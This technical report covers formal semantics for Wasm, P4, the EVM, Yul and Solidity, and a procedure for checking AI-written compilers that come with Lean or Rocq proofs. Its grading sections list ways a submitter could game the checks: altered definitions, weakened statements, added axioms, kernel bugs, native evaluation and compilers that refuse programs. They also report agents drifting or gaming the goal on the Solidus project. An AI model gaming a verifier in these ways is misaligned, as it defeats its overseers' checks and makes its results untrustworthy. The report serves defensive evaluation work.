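By 2023 the Wasm community had to maintain the formal rules, the prose and the definitions for two proof assistants by hand. Whenever the language changed, someone had to change each of them and hope that they still agreed. Rossberg and others designed SpecTec to generate them all from one source. The rule for a conditional whose condition is true looks like this in SpecTec, as Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *P4-SpecTec*, reproduce it:

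```
rule Step/if-true:
  (CONST I32 c) (IF bt instr_1* ELSE instr_2*)  ~>  (BLOCK bt instr_1*)
  -- if c =/= 0
```

If the value on top of the stack isn't zero, the `IF` becomes a block containing the first branch's instructions. The last line is the rule's condition. SpecTec turns such rules into the standard's formulas and prose, and can also run them as an interpreter. Rossberg stresses that SpecTec is an ordinary translation program and uses no AI.

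The Wasm Community Group voted in March 2025 to write future editions of the standard in SpecTec, and Rossberg planned to produce the official Wasm 3.0 standard with it. SpecTec's interpreter passed all applicable tests in the official suite. Since the interpreter runs the same algorithms that SpecTec prints as prose, the tests also check that prose.

The interpreter that SpecTec generated, however, relied on the older reference interpreter to read and validate modules. Lee and colleagues explain that SpecTec can execute only regular, deterministic rules, and Wasm's typing rules are not in that form, so a grader cannot use the generated interpreter to judge a type checker. As of March 2025, the editors also still wrote the definitions of numeric operations, including shifts, by hand, so SpecTec would not have prevented the mistake in WasmCert.

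The outputs for proof assistants are at different stages:

- **Rocq** is the furthest along. Cupello, in *IL2Coq*, built a first translation, for Wasm 1.0. Imperial College London's project page reports that the group has since used the generated definitions to prove type soundness for both 1.0 and 2.0.
- **Isabelle** appears in the README of *Wasm SpecTec* as one of the formats that a backend could generate.
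- **Lean** had an early version in April 2023, when Breitner (2023) posted generated definitions from an unfinished branch. In a pull request of November 2025, nomeata (2025) started afresh by adapting the Rocq backend. The new backend processes the 2.0 rules and, without their function definitions, the 3.0 rules. The pull request is a place for notes and isn't meant for merging.

A grader who wants generated definitions today should therefore use Rocq. For Isabelle, WasmCert-Isabelle is still the natural choice.

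### The same approach for P4

P4 is a language for programming network switches and other devices that process packets. Its official specification is 190 pages of informal prose. For example, it explains the conditional statement mostly by relying on what readers know from other languages. The reference compiler has 300,000 lines of C++ and has diverged from the specification. Generic types entered the specification in 2021, but the compiler handled some combinations of generics and type inference wrongly until March 2025.

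Lee and colleagues' P4-SpecTec reuses SpecTec's notation but restricts it to what they call algorithmic inference rules, whose conditions a machine can evaluate in order. This removes the limitation that affected Wasm's typing rules, and P4-SpecTec produces a type checker as well as an interpreter and a prose document. While writing and testing the P4 definition, they found 24 bugs in the specification and the reference compiler. The P4 Language Design Working Group has adopted P4-SpecTec for writing the specification, on condition that its developers document it, connect it to the community's automatic tests and allow a transitional period.

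With these rules, a grader can test an AI-written P4 compiler or type checker. The definition excludes concurrency, undefined values and device-dependent features. It also has no output for a proof assistant, so proving a theorem about a submission would require one of the separate P4 formalizations in Rocq or HOL4, which no longer change and roughly match an older version of the language. Other groups are already reusing the tool, and *SpecTrum* (2026) applies it to Ethereum's consensus rules.

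### Talos

mfornet, in *Show HN*, a post of June 2026, announced Talos, a Wasm interpreter in Lean from a company called Cajal. Its purpose is to support proofs about compiled programs. A developer compiles a Rust or C++ function to Wasm and proves in Lean that the result does what it should. The README of *Talos* explains that the definitions that run a program are also the ones that people reason about. The developers use AI agents heavily to write the code and the proofs, so Talos is itself the kind of submission that a grader might receive.

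The interpreter is currently in the trusted base, so if it shifted numbers incorrectly, a claim about a program could be proved in Lean and still be false on every real engine. The developers plan to pass the official test suite first. Once SpecTec can generate a complete Lean definition of Wasm, they intend to prove the interpreter correct under that definition, which would remove it from the trusted base. This plan depends on a Lean backend that was still experimental in November 2025.

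Soundness alone would not be enough for Talos's purpose. If the interpreter always returns the same bit pattern for NaN, or always grants a request for more memory, a theorem about a program might not hold on an engine that behaves differently. The grader should also require completeness, or restrict the theorems to programs whose results are the same on every conforming engine.

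## The Ethereum Virtual Machine: KEVM and the other formal models

Wasm lets engines differ on a few results, but the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) doesn't, because every node of the Ethereum network runs every transaction and all nodes have to reach the same result. The EVM is a stack machine that computes with 256-bit words. Developers usually write its programs, called smart contracts, in Solidity or Vyper and compile them to bytecode. Each contract has permanent storage, a table that maps 256-bit keys to 256-bit values. Contracts can also hold ether, Ethereum's currency, and call one another. Every instruction uses gas, and the sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for what the transaction uses. If a call runs out of gas, the machine undoes all of that call's changes but doesn't refund the gas.

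Bytecode has no undefined behaviour of the kind C has, because popping an empty stack or jumping to a bad address is an error with a defined result. It also cannot run forever. Card and Marmsoler's *Isabelle/EVM* proves this for its model by showing that every step lowers the total gas in all open calls, except that a return may leave the total unchanged and lower only the number of open calls. A correctness theorem with bytecode as the source language therefore needs neither a premise about undefined behaviour nor a clause about divergence.

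### One instruction in KEVM

KEVM is a definition of the EVM in K, the rewriting framework that also has a semantics of C. The company Runtime Verification maintains it and publishes summaries that combine the small rewriting steps of an instruction into one rule. Without the cells that stay the same, the summary of ADD is

```
<k>          ADD           =>  (nothing)
<wordStack>  W0 : W1 : WS  =>  chop(W0 + W1) : WS
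<pc>         PC            =>  PC + 1
<gas>        G             =>  G - Gverylow<SCHED>

requires     Gverylow<SCHED> <= G
```

The function `chop` takes the remainder modulo 2²⁵⁶. `SCHED` is the schedule, KEVM's name for a protocol version, and `Gverylow<SCHED>` is the gas used by simple arithmetic in that version, which is 3 in the versions discussed here. Suppose 2²⁵⁶ − 1 is on top of the stack with 2 below it, and 10 gas remains. The sum is 2²⁵⁶ + 1, so ADD replaces both numbers with 1 and leaves 7 gas. If only 2 gas remained, the condition in the last line would fail, and another rule would end the call with an out-of-gas error.

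The gas cost of SSTORE, which writes to storage, depends on the history of the slot. If the write is the transaction's first access to the slot, it costs 2,200 gas when the value stays the same, 22,100 when it replaces zero with a nonzero value, and 5,000 for any other change. Setting a slot back to zero earns a refund at the end of the transaction. SSTORE also fails unless more than 2,300 gas remains, even if the write itself costs less. An AI-written interpreter has to reproduce these rules exactly, since a node that charged one unit too much would get a different result from the rest of the network.

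### Five models

A grader can choose among at least five executable models. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) compares them, and Baek develops one of them, Jaune. The versions in the table are, from oldest to newest, Shanghai, Cancun, Prague, Osaka, BPO1, BPO2 and Amsterdam.

| Model | Written in | Versions | Reported conformance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
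| KEVM | K | Up to Amsterdam | Runs official tests; no single count | No small kernel checks its proofs |
| EVMYulLean | Lean 4 | Cancun | 22,330 of 22,332 tests | Precompiles run as external code |
| Jaune | Lean 4 | Prague to BPO2; Amsterdam as a prerelease | 34,205 of 34,205 cases | Nothing before Prague |
| Verifereum | HOL4 | Osaka | 17,129 of 17,423 tests | 294 failing tests |
| Isabelle/EVM | Isabelle/HOL | Shanghai, Cancun | 1,966 of 2,669 files | No precompiles |

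Precompiles are built-in contracts for expensive operations such as recovering the signer of a message. Nodes run them as native code.

The same KEVM definition can be used for both testing and proofs. Runtime Verification's project documentation, *KEVM*, describes one backend that runs concrete programs and another that runs them on symbolic inputs. It also lists a subset of Ethereum's blockchain tests among the test targets. A grader who uses KEVM for proofs has to trust K's prover.

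The company Nethermind wrote EVMYulLean from the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's original mathematical specification. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) explains that the developers followed the official tests where these disagreed with the Yellow Paper. They consulted KEVM to understand the differences. For example, the tests require the machine to deduct the gas for extra memory first, then calculate the rest of an instruction's gas cost from what remains. EVMYulLean passes its precompiles to C or Python programs, so a proof about a contract that uses one needs additional assumptions.

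Jaune defines every precompile in Lean and also covers the processing of whole blocks. Its theorems and tests share the function that executes a block, so the tests run the same definitions used in the proofs. Baek also compared Jaune with the live network, using formulas proved from the model to predict the gas for two kinds of transaction. All 4,290 transactions in the main comparison had used exactly the predicted amount. This is good evidence for a few instructions under BPO2, and it doesn't depend on the official tests.

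Verifereum uses the same proof assistant as CakeML, so it would be the natural target semantics for an EVM back end for CakeML. Baek doesn't explain its 294 failures, and a grader should find out which instructions they involve. Isabelle/EVM is the smallest of the five models with a known size, with about 150 instructions in 3,308 lines. It treats Ethereum's hash function, Keccak-256, as an unknown function in proofs and computes it with a Haskell library in tests.

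### Why the test counts cannot be ranked

The percentages range from 74 for Isabelle/EVM to 100 for Jaune, but Isabelle/EVM counted test files and Jaune counted single test cases. Isabelle/EVM's suite had 25,871 tests in 2,793 files, about nine per file, and its total of 2,669 leaves out 124 files that were malformed or timed out. Jaune's cases came from 5,006 files. If one failing test fails its whole file, counting files gives a lower score than counting tests.

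The treatment of precompiles makes a bigger difference. At least 440 of Isabelle/EVM's 703 failing files need a precompile, and without those failures its score would be about 90%. EVMYulLean passes tests of this kind, but its Lean definitions only call a C or Python program that computes the answer, so a pass is evidence about that program.

The protocol versions and test releases also differ. Jaune's cases include 17,423 for Osaka, the same number that Verifereum ran, so both may have used the same set and their figures may be comparable. Even so, Baek warns against comparing the figures directly.

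No project in the table reports a result on tests it had held back. Nethermind changed its definitions until they passed the tests, and Jaune's test run must finish without failures. So a perfect score shows that the model handles every situation in the suite, but gives no estimate of the error rate outside it. The developers of the K semantics of C got such an estimate by holding tests back. The grader of an EVM interpreter can get one by generating new programs and comparing their results on the submission, two of the models and an ordinary Ethereum client.

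### Pinning a protocol version

Ethereum changes its rules every few months. Mainnet, the live network, moved to Prague on 7 May 2025, to Osaka on 3 December 2025, and to BPO1 and BPO2 over the following five weeks. The next upgrade, Amsterdam, reached a test network on 6 October 2026 and will change gas prices.

A grade therefore holds for one version. Shanghai introduced the instruction PUSH0, which pushes a zero, and code that executes it stops with an error under any earlier version. A compiler can also pass under an old version and fail under the current one. Since Osaka, no transaction may have a gas limit above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). If a call to code from an AI-written compiler needs 20 million gas, it can succeed under EVMYulLean's Cancun rules, but nobody can send it as a transaction on mainnet today.

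The frozen statement should name the protocol version and the exact commit of the semantics, and the grader should record the release of the test suite. Baek does all of this, though a newer release of the suite has since replaced the one it used. If an upgrade changes the gas cost of ADD, a proof that leaves the cost symbolic, as KEVM's rule does, may still hold without edits, whereas a proof that relies on the cost being 3 does not.

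Deployed bytecode makes this more serious, because nobody can change it. WETH9, a contract that wraps ether as a token, dates from December 2017, and its code has run under every version since. A compiler's output may also still be running after the version used to grade the compiler has been replaced. The grader can ask for a theorem that holds for every version the semantics covers, as Baek's theorems do for Prague, Osaka, BPO1 and BPO2. The grader must then check the submission again when a new version comes out.

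### Proving two models equivalent

A proof that two models agree would cover programs that no test suite contains. Runtime Verification has started one for KEVM and EVMYulLean, and Runtime Verification's *EVM Equivalence* documents the method. A tool translates KEVM's compiled rules into Lean. A function `map` turns a KEVM state into an EVMYulLean state, and the claim for each instruction is

$$p \to_{\text{KEVM}} p' \implies \text{step}(\text{map}(p)) = \text{map}(p')$$

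where `step` is EVMYulLean's function for executing an instruction. KEVM represents words as integers of unlimited size, while EVMYulLean has a type of 256-bit words, so each proof must show that the arithmetic agrees. For division, the main obligation is that mapping two words and then dividing them gives the same answer as dividing first and then mapping the result.

The documentation works through a class of 14 instructions that includes division, shifts and bitwise operations. It leaves open some proof obligations and other classes of instruction. The theorems cover single instructions, apply only to Cancun and assume enough gas. The developers expect the result to extend to whole programs but have not proved this. According to Runtime Verification, the repository had 309 handwritten theorems in October 2025, along with 73 axioms from the translation and 17 that the developers added.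 Some of the axioms are theorems that nobody has proved yet, and others supply the results of EVMYulLean's external functions. The translation tool is also part of the trusted base.

The project has proved only the direction from KEVM to EVMYulLean. The missing direction matters less than it would for C, because EVMYulLean's `step` is a function with one result, so wherever KEVM can take a step, the theorem determines what EVMYulLean does. But the theorem assumes enough gas, so it doesn't cover runs that run out of gas, and optimizers change which runs those are. The two models are also not independent, since Nethermind consulted KEVM. A finished proof would let a grader transfer theorems between the models, but it could not reveal a mistake that both share.

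### Gas and the correctness of a compiler

An interpreter has to match the semantics on every run, including the gas used. The same condition would reject every optimizer that saves gas. For example, optimizing PUSH 2, PUSH 3, ADD to PUSH 5 reduces gas use from 9 to 3, since each instruction uses 3 gas.

| Gas at the start | Original code | Optimized code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 on the stack, 91 gas left | 5 on the stack, 97 gas left |
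| 6 | Out of gas | 5 on the stack, 3 gas left |

The runs differ in both rows, although the optimizer did its job. The condition has to allow such differences without allowing wrong results. Write run(p, s, g) = (r, s′, g₁) if the code p, started in state s with g gas, finishes with result r, new state s′ and g₁ gas left. The result includes the returned data and whether the call succeeded or reverted. For an optimizer that turns p into q, the first half of the condition is

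$$\text{run}(p,s,g) = (r,s',g_1) \implies \exists\, g_2 \ge g_1.\ \text{run}(q,s,g) = (r,s',g_2)$$

In words, whenever the original finishes, the optimized code finishes with the same result and at least as much gas left. This guarantees nothing about runs in which the original runs out of gas, such as the second row of the table. An optimizer could make the code empty the contract's account in exactly those cases. The second half prevents this:

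$$\text{run}(q,s,g) = (r,s',g_2) \implies \exists\, h \ge g,\ g_1.\ \text{run}(p,s,h) = (r,s',g_1)$$

With enough gas, the original code would do whatever the optimized code does. In the second row, the original also produces 5 if it starts with 9 gas.

The first half is strict, since real optimizers sometimes make a rare path use more gas so that a common one uses less. A grader who wants to permit that can replace g₂ ≥ g₁ with a fixed allowance for each call. Dropping the first half altogether would be a mistake, because code that always runs out of gas satisfies the second half. CakeML's memory clause has the same weakness, although the EVM at least undoes a half-finished transfer. The failure can still do damage if another contract made the call, because that contract continues with the gas it has left and, if it doesn't check for failure, may record a payment that never happened.

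The GASLEFT instruction puts the remaining gas on the stack, so an EVM program can branch on it, whereas a CakeML program cannot read its clock. Suppose a contract reverts if fewer than 95 units remain after the addition in the example. If it starts with 100 units, the original code reverts and the optimized code continues, so the optimization violates the first half of the condition for this program. The second half still holds, because the original also continues if it starts with 104.

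The simplest remedy is to require the optimizer to leave any contract that contains GASLEFT unchanged. A less restrictive remedy treats each use of GASLEFT as an event whose value comes from the machine, like the `read→5` in the C examples. The theorem then requires the optimized code to do what the original would do after the same readings. If GASLEFT could return any number without the event being recorded, an optimizer could replace it with 0 and make the contract revert every time.

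A contract without GASLEFT can still depend on gas because it passes gas to the contracts it calls, and a called contract may succeed with more gas where it used to fail. The theorem can treat the results of these calls as inputs and require correct behaviour for every possible result, as Baek does in proofs about Uniswap, a token exchange. This approach does not cover how the optimization affects those results.

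A transaction may need a higher gas limit than the amount of gas it uses. For a WETH9 withdrawal that empties an account, Baek's example uses 35,144 gas and is refunded 4,800, so the receipt shows 30,344. The theorem requires a limit of at least 35,955, partly because the EVM sets aside gas for the recipient of the ether and returns it only after the transfer. That limit is sufficient but may not be the minimum. The condition for optimizers covers such cases because it applies at every starting amount of gas g. A test that compares only receipts could miss an optimizer whose output needs a higher limit, and users' wallets might then set the limit too low.

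### Yul

Grading a compiler also requires a formal semantics of its source language. Yul is a small language between Solidity and bytecode. It has variables, functions, loops and conditionals, and uses EVM instructions for the rest. Yul has formal semantics in the theorem provers Lean and ACL2.

EVMYulLean contains one of the Lean versions, an interpreter with fuel. Its Yul and EVM semantics share one function for the instructions that mean the same in both, which makes compiler proofs easier. But if this function computed ADD wrongly, the compiler's proof would still succeed, as with WasmCert's wrong shift, and only the EVM tests could reveal the mistake. Yul had no official tests, so Nethermind wrote a small suite.

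Nethermind lists several things that this Yul semantics omits:

- It has no gas. The condition for optimizers therefore has no g₁ to compare with, and a compiler theorem can require only that the bytecode gives the Yul program's result if it gets enough gas. A Yul loop that never ends corresponds to bytecode that runs out of gas at every limit.
- It has no CREATE or CREATE2, the instructions with which one contract deploys another. A grader cannot use it for a compiler's handling of contracts that create other contracts.
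- It has no instructions that inspect a contract's code or its size. Any optimizer changes these, so they need a rule of their own, as GASLEFT does.
- When a contract receives ether, the semantics doesn't run that contract's code.

The last omission could hide a serious bug. In July 2023, attackers took tens of millions of dollars from pools on Curve, an exchange whose contracts are written in Vyper. In the source code, all functions that move funds shared one lock, but three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own. When a pool sent ether to the attackers' contract, that contract's code ran and called a second pool function, whose lock was free. In a model where receiving ether never runs code, such an attack would not expose a Yul compiler that broke locks this way.

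In July 2026 the company powdr published a Yul compiler with a correctness proof in Lean. According to Baek, it has its own EVM semantics for Osaka, which passes all of the project's Osaka tests. The theorem is a forward simulation, which is enough for a deterministic target such as the EVM. It guarantees that some amount of gas suffices but sets no limit on that amount. Code that uses a thousand times more gas than necessary would satisfy it, so a grader who reused the statement would have to measure gas on a set of contracts. The theorem also depends on the hypothesis `ExternalsRealized`, and a grader should check that real executions meet it.

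Other verified compilers treat gas differently. DeepSEA has its own source language, whose semantics charges gas, and guarantees that the compiled code uses no more than that amount. Verity's theorem doesn't model gas and covers compilation only as far as Yul. Verity relies on solc, the standard Solidity compiler, to turn the Yul into bytecode. Solidus, a Yul compiler from the investment firm Paradigm, allows compiled code to run out of gas and sets no bound on its gas use.

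### Solidity

Solidity has several formal semantics, but none is as authoritative as the official rules are for Wasm. Card and Marmsoler mention Isabelle/Solidity, a verifier called SolidiKeY and another based on Dafny. A grader who adopted one of these as a fixed standard could reject a compiler for following solc where solc and that standard disagree.

With the models of the EVM and Yul, a grader can require proofs for an EVM interpreter, a bytecode optimizer, a Yul optimizer or a compiler from Yul to bytecode. For a complete Solidity compiler, no generally accepted theorem covers the step from Solidity to Yul. This step chooses where each variable goes in storage, and the Vyper bug was a mistake in this kind of choice. The grader can compare the submission with solc on many contracts, but this also rewards copying solc's bugs. For a single important contract, the grader can ignore the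 source language and prove the bytecode correct against a specification written for that contract, as the EquiVM project does.

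## Accepting or rejecting a submission that comes with a proof

Once the grader has a semantics, a submission can include a proof, and a machine can do most of the marking. Acceptance by the proof assistant's kernel isn't enough, because the submitter may have proved a different theorem from the one the grader asked for, and because checking a Lean or Rocq file also runs code that the submitter wrote. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI has no bad intentions, because if its training rewarded accepted proofs, it may have learned to exploit gaps in the checks.

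### The procedure

1. Pin the semantics. Record its exact commit, the version of the proof assistant and the version of every library. Otherwise a change by the maintainers could alter a definition after the grader has set the task.
2. Write the correctness statement as a property of an unknown compiler. For the toy language of the first section, this is

```lean
   def Correct (compile : Expr → List Instr) : Prop :=
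     ∀ e s env, exec (compile e) s env = eval e env :: s
   ```
3. Freeze both, along with the build configuration and the marking scripts. Store hashes of these files where the submitter can't reach them.
4. Let the submitter change only the compiler and its proofs. Comparing the hashes catches a changed definition, such as an `eval` that returns 0 for every expression. In Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark listed in Lean's package registry, the solver may edit only `Submission.lean` and its helper files.
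5. Delete any compiled files that came with the submission, build the frozen files first, then build the submission in a sandbox without network access. This catches proofs that don't compile and compiled files that don't match their source.
6. Compare the compiled statement with the frozen one. This catches a weakened conclusion, an extra hypothesis, or a changed definition that the submitter put in a new file instead of a frozen one.
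7. List the axioms that the theorem depends on, with `Print Assumptions` in Rocq or `#print axioms` in Lean. This catches unfinished proofs and added axioms.
8. Replay the proof in a separate kernel process. This catches a theorem that the submitter's code recorded as proved without sending it to the kernel.

For step 6, the grader can write a file with one line:

```lean
theorem accepted : Correct Submission.compile := Submission.compile_correct
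```

If the submitter proved the equation only for the empty stack, or only for expressions without multiplication, the grader's line doesn't type-check. Baek restates 758 theorems this way so that nobody can weaken one unnoticed. But Lean files can define new notation, which a hostile submission could use to change the meaning of the grader's line.

Comparator, which the Lean FRO (the organisation behind Lean) developed for competitions in which language models write proofs, avoids that problem. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it builds the trusted file and the submission in sandboxes, exports both in compiled form and checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. It then checks the axioms and replays the proof. The grader has to declare `compile` as a "definition hole", which the submitter fills in. Comparator checks only a hole's name, type and axioms,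 and according to the documentation, submitters can game this. In one of its examples, the problem asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false", and a solver fills in the Riemann hypothesis itself. Similarly, if `compile` may return an error, a submitter could write a compiler that rejects every program.

In step 7, a Lean proof should depend on no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard principles of Lean's logic. A proof that contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing argument, also depends on `sorryAx`. In Rocq, a lemma that ends with `Admitted` appears under its own name in the list of assumptions. A submitter could declare `axiom compile_ok : Correct compile` and prove the theorem in one line, so the grader should fix the list of permitted axioms in advance. Baek reports that Lean's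 `#print axioms` command can miss axioms reached through imported inductive types. Baek's script follows the dependencies of all 102,116 constants in a library, which takes less than seven minutes.

For step 8, Lean has `lean4checker`, which replays every declaration in the compiled files through the kernel, and Rocq has `rocqchk`. Baek's library, which has about 725,000 lines of Lean, took 73 minutes to build and 65 minutes to replay on a ten-core computer.

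### A statement that looks right and is empty

All eight steps can succeed on a worthless compiler if the frozen statement is itself faulty. Suppose the grader adds a hypothesis that the expression is well-formed:

```lean
-- Intended: numbers and variables are well-formed, and so are
-- sums and products of well-formed expressions.
inductive WellFormed : Expr → Prop where
  | add {a b : Expr} : WellFormed a → WellFormed b → WellFormed (.add a b)
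  | mul {a b : Expr} : WellFormed a → WellFormed b → WellFormed (.mul a b)

def compile (_ : Expr) : List Instr := []

theorem none_exist {e : Expr} (h : WellFormed e) : False := by
  induction h <;> assumption

theorem compile_correct (e : Expr) (s : List Int) (env : String → Int)
    (h : WellFormed e) : exec (compile e) s env = eval e env :: s :=
  (none_exist h).elim
```

The definition of a well-formed expression has no rules for numbers and variables. A well-formed sum needs two smaller well-formed expressions, each of those needs two more, and so on, so no expression is well-formed. The theorem is therefore true even for a compiler that never emits an instruction, and the proof uses no axioms.

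Before freezing the statement, the grader should prove that some ordinary programs satisfy all the hypotheses together. Trying to prove `WellFormed (.add (.num 2) (.num 3))` would reveal the mistake here. The grader should also prove that the statement is false for a deliberately broken compiler. The original `Correct` is false for the compiler that emits ADD for both operators, because 2 \* 3 leaves 5 on the stack instead of 6. With the faulty hypothesis, no such proof exists.

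Even careful authors write hypotheses that fail in practice. Baek's early theorems about Ethereum's deposit contract assumed that certain system contracts contained no bytes for call or create instructions. One of those contracts, as deployed, does contain such bytes, so the theorems didn't apply to the live network. Baek later proved the assumption false and replaced it.

### Faults in the kernel

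Replaying a proof cannot reveal a bug in the kernel that does the replay. Lean had several such bugs in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not put Comparator's users at risk.

The next bug was worse. It allowed a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The disproof was written with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. skybrian's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the bug also affected Comparator. The independent checker nanoda, written in Rust, didn't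 have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists further fixes, including one for another bug that Comparator's users were exposed to.

Parts of a proof assistant outside the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting strings. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

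With any of these faults, a submitter could get a proof of `compile_correct` accepted for a compiler that doesn't work. A second kernel makes this harder, because both must accept the false proof. Comparator can use nanoda alongside the official kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another option, a checker written in Lean itself that is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The grader should also run a few compiled programs, since a compiler with a false proof will probably miscompile some of them.

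Pinning the Lean version, as in step 1, also keeps that version's bugs. The grader can build the submission with the pinned version but replay the exported proof in up-to-date checkers that can read it. After each soundness fix, the grader should recheck the submissions that have already passed.

### Computation inside proofs

Some proofs are mostly computation. For example, a submission may include a function that checks a large table and returns true if the table is valid. The kernel can evaluate the function, but this may be slow. Lean's `native_decide` instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer.

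Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, so the grader would depend on an unverified compiler to accept a proof about the submitted one. It also adds every replacement function, which is a faster version of a definition, often written in C, that only compiled code uses. If the two versions disagree on any input, native evaluation can prove a false theorem. According to Baek, EVMYulLean computes hashes with C functions, so a native proof about a contract that hashes data would depend on that C code.

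Through Lean 4.28, every native proof depended on the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each computation adds its own axiom. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) gives an example where `#print axioms` lists `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, so a reader can see which result the proof assumes. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, explains how to permit all such axioms with a name pattern, but recommends against this for untrusted code. A submitter could give a false axiom a matching name.

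For AI submissions, the grader should forbid native evaluation. Checking proofs without it can take a modest amount of computing time. Baek's proofs about deployed contracts depend on 34 certificates that the kernel itself evaluates, and checking all of them takes about 12 minutes of computing time.

Rocq has two fast evaluators, `vm_compute` and `native_compute`, and the latter uses the OCaml compiler. `Print Assumptions` doesn't report the use of either, so the grader has to check for them separately. This check is worthwhile because the CertiCoq-Wasm project found an unsoundness in `vm_compute`.

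### The Solidus contest

In July 2026 Paradigm opened a public contest to improve Solidus, its verified compiler from Yul to EVM bytecode. Anyone may rewrite the compiler to produce cheaper contracts, as long as the theorem `Solidus.compile_correct` still holds. The contest follows most of the procedure above, as Paradigm's *How it works* sets out:

| Step | Solidus rule |
|---|---|
| Pin | The EVM semantics and the Lean version are fixed |
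| Freeze | Submitters may not change the compiler's entry point, the theorems, the semantics or the scoring scripts |
| Submitter's part | Every compiler pass, intermediate language and internal proof |
| Rebuild | A public build, then a second one on a private machine, offline and in a sandbox |
| Compare | Both machines check the hashes, and the frozen theorems must compile with the new code |
| Axioms | Exactly the three standard ones, for the main theorem and for one about contract creation |
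| Replay | Not mentioned |

The rules also don't mention comparing compiled statements. For competitions with high rewards, the Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator, which does both missing checks. The Solidus contest offers only a place on a leaderboard, but a grader with more at stake should add both checks.

The theorem determines only whether a submission passes. Its score is the total gas needed to deploy a private set of contracts and run a fixed list of transactions on them. Each byte of bytecode adds 200 gas at deployment. An optimization that adds 100 bytes therefore uses 20,000 more gas at deployment, and if it saves 50 gas per call, it lowers the total only when there are more than 400 calls. To set a record, a submission must reduce the total by at least 0.1%. Paradigm's *Submit a record* limits each account to three private scoring runs a day, and Paradigm never publishes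 results for single contracts. Both rules make it harder to tune a compiler to the private set.

Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) lists a starting total of 90,698,381 gas for the reference compiler on 22 July. By 30 July, six people had set 13 records and cut the total by 33%, to 60,779,473. The largest single improvement was almost 19%, on the first day of records, and the last was 0.16%. The starting point was weak, though. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the original version produced almost three times as much bytecode as solc. The leaderboard has no total for solc, so it doesn't show how much of that gap remains.

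AI agents, mainly using GPT-5.6, wrote all of the original Solidus code and proofs. The work took more than 1,700 hours of agent time and would have cost about $150,000 at API prices. People still decided which changes to the specification were acceptable, because agents that made those decisions tended to drift or game the goal.

### What the Solidus theorem assumes

For every input, the compiled bytecode must produce the same output as the Yul program. The theorem doesn't cover gas or memory layout, so a function that needs far more gas than before can be detected only through the score, and only if the private transactions use that function.

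The semantics models only the state of the contract that Solidus compiles. All other contracts belong to an outside world that may behave in any deterministic way, so the Yul program and the bytecode get the same result if they make the same external call. The agents first spent days trying to prove equivalence for every state of a concrete outside world. The people on the project then suggested allowing any outside world, which gave a stronger theorem that was easier to prove.

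This assumption doesn't cover a call whose result changes because the optimized contract passes on a different amount of gas. A grader who reuses the statement should also check how it treats a called contract that calls back before the first call has finished. Attackers exploited the Curve pools with this kind of callback.

The theorem rules out stack overflow in the compiled code. The compiler must therefore determine in advance how much of the EVM's stack a program can use, which is impossible when the depth of recursion depends on the input. Solidus rejects such programs and recommends that developers write loops instead.

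The proof does not cover solc, which Solidus still uses to translate Solidity into Yul, or the correctness of Solidus's EVM semantics, which is a modified copy of Nethermind's. Baek found no published result for that copy on the official Ethereum tests, so a grader should run those tests before relying on the semantics.

### Fixing a semantics for Solidity

Paradigm also wants to verify the step from Solidity to Yul, which requires a Solidity semantics that can be frozen. It wrote one in Lean, called solidity-lean, and opened a second contest, the Spec Hunt, to find mistakes in it. Under the rules in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, a contestant submits a Solidity file that names a contract and a call. The contest software runs the call twice, once with solc and a real EVM and once with the Lean semantics, and compares the outcome, returned data, error data, events and storage.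 Differences in gas don't count, and inline assembly is out of scope.

If the two runs differ, an AI agent finds the cause, corrects the semantics and credits the contestant. A second report of the same mistake earns nothing, because the runs no longer differ once the semantics is corrected. Paradigm warns against leaving decisions about a specification to agents, but it allows this here, where solc provides an outside check on each correction. Since corrections are checked against solc, the semantics will copy any mistakes in solc.

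Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* lists 61 confirmed findings for the leading contestant and about 250 for the top ten together. Some are coverage gaps, where the semantics rejects a program that solc accepts. A grader would notice these when ordinary programs fail. Others are soundness gaps, where the semantics gives a wrong answer, as WasmCert did for shifts. It is too early to freeze solidity-lean as a grading standard while contestants are still finding soundness gaps.

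### What to measure beside correctness

Like CompCert's theorem, the Solidus theorem holds even for a compiler that rejects every program, and it holds whether the generated code is good or bad. After the proof passes, the grader should measure at least three things.

The grader should first check how much of a private acceptance corpus the compiler accepts, and only then measure speed, because a compiler can lower its total by refusing the slowest programs. If three programs take 10, 20 and 70 units to run with the reference compiler, a submission that refuses the third has a total of 30 instead of 100 without having optimized anything. The grader can require the submission to accept every program that the reference compiler accepts, or heavily penalize each refusal. Paradigm's published rules don't explain how the contest scores a contract that the compiler refuses.

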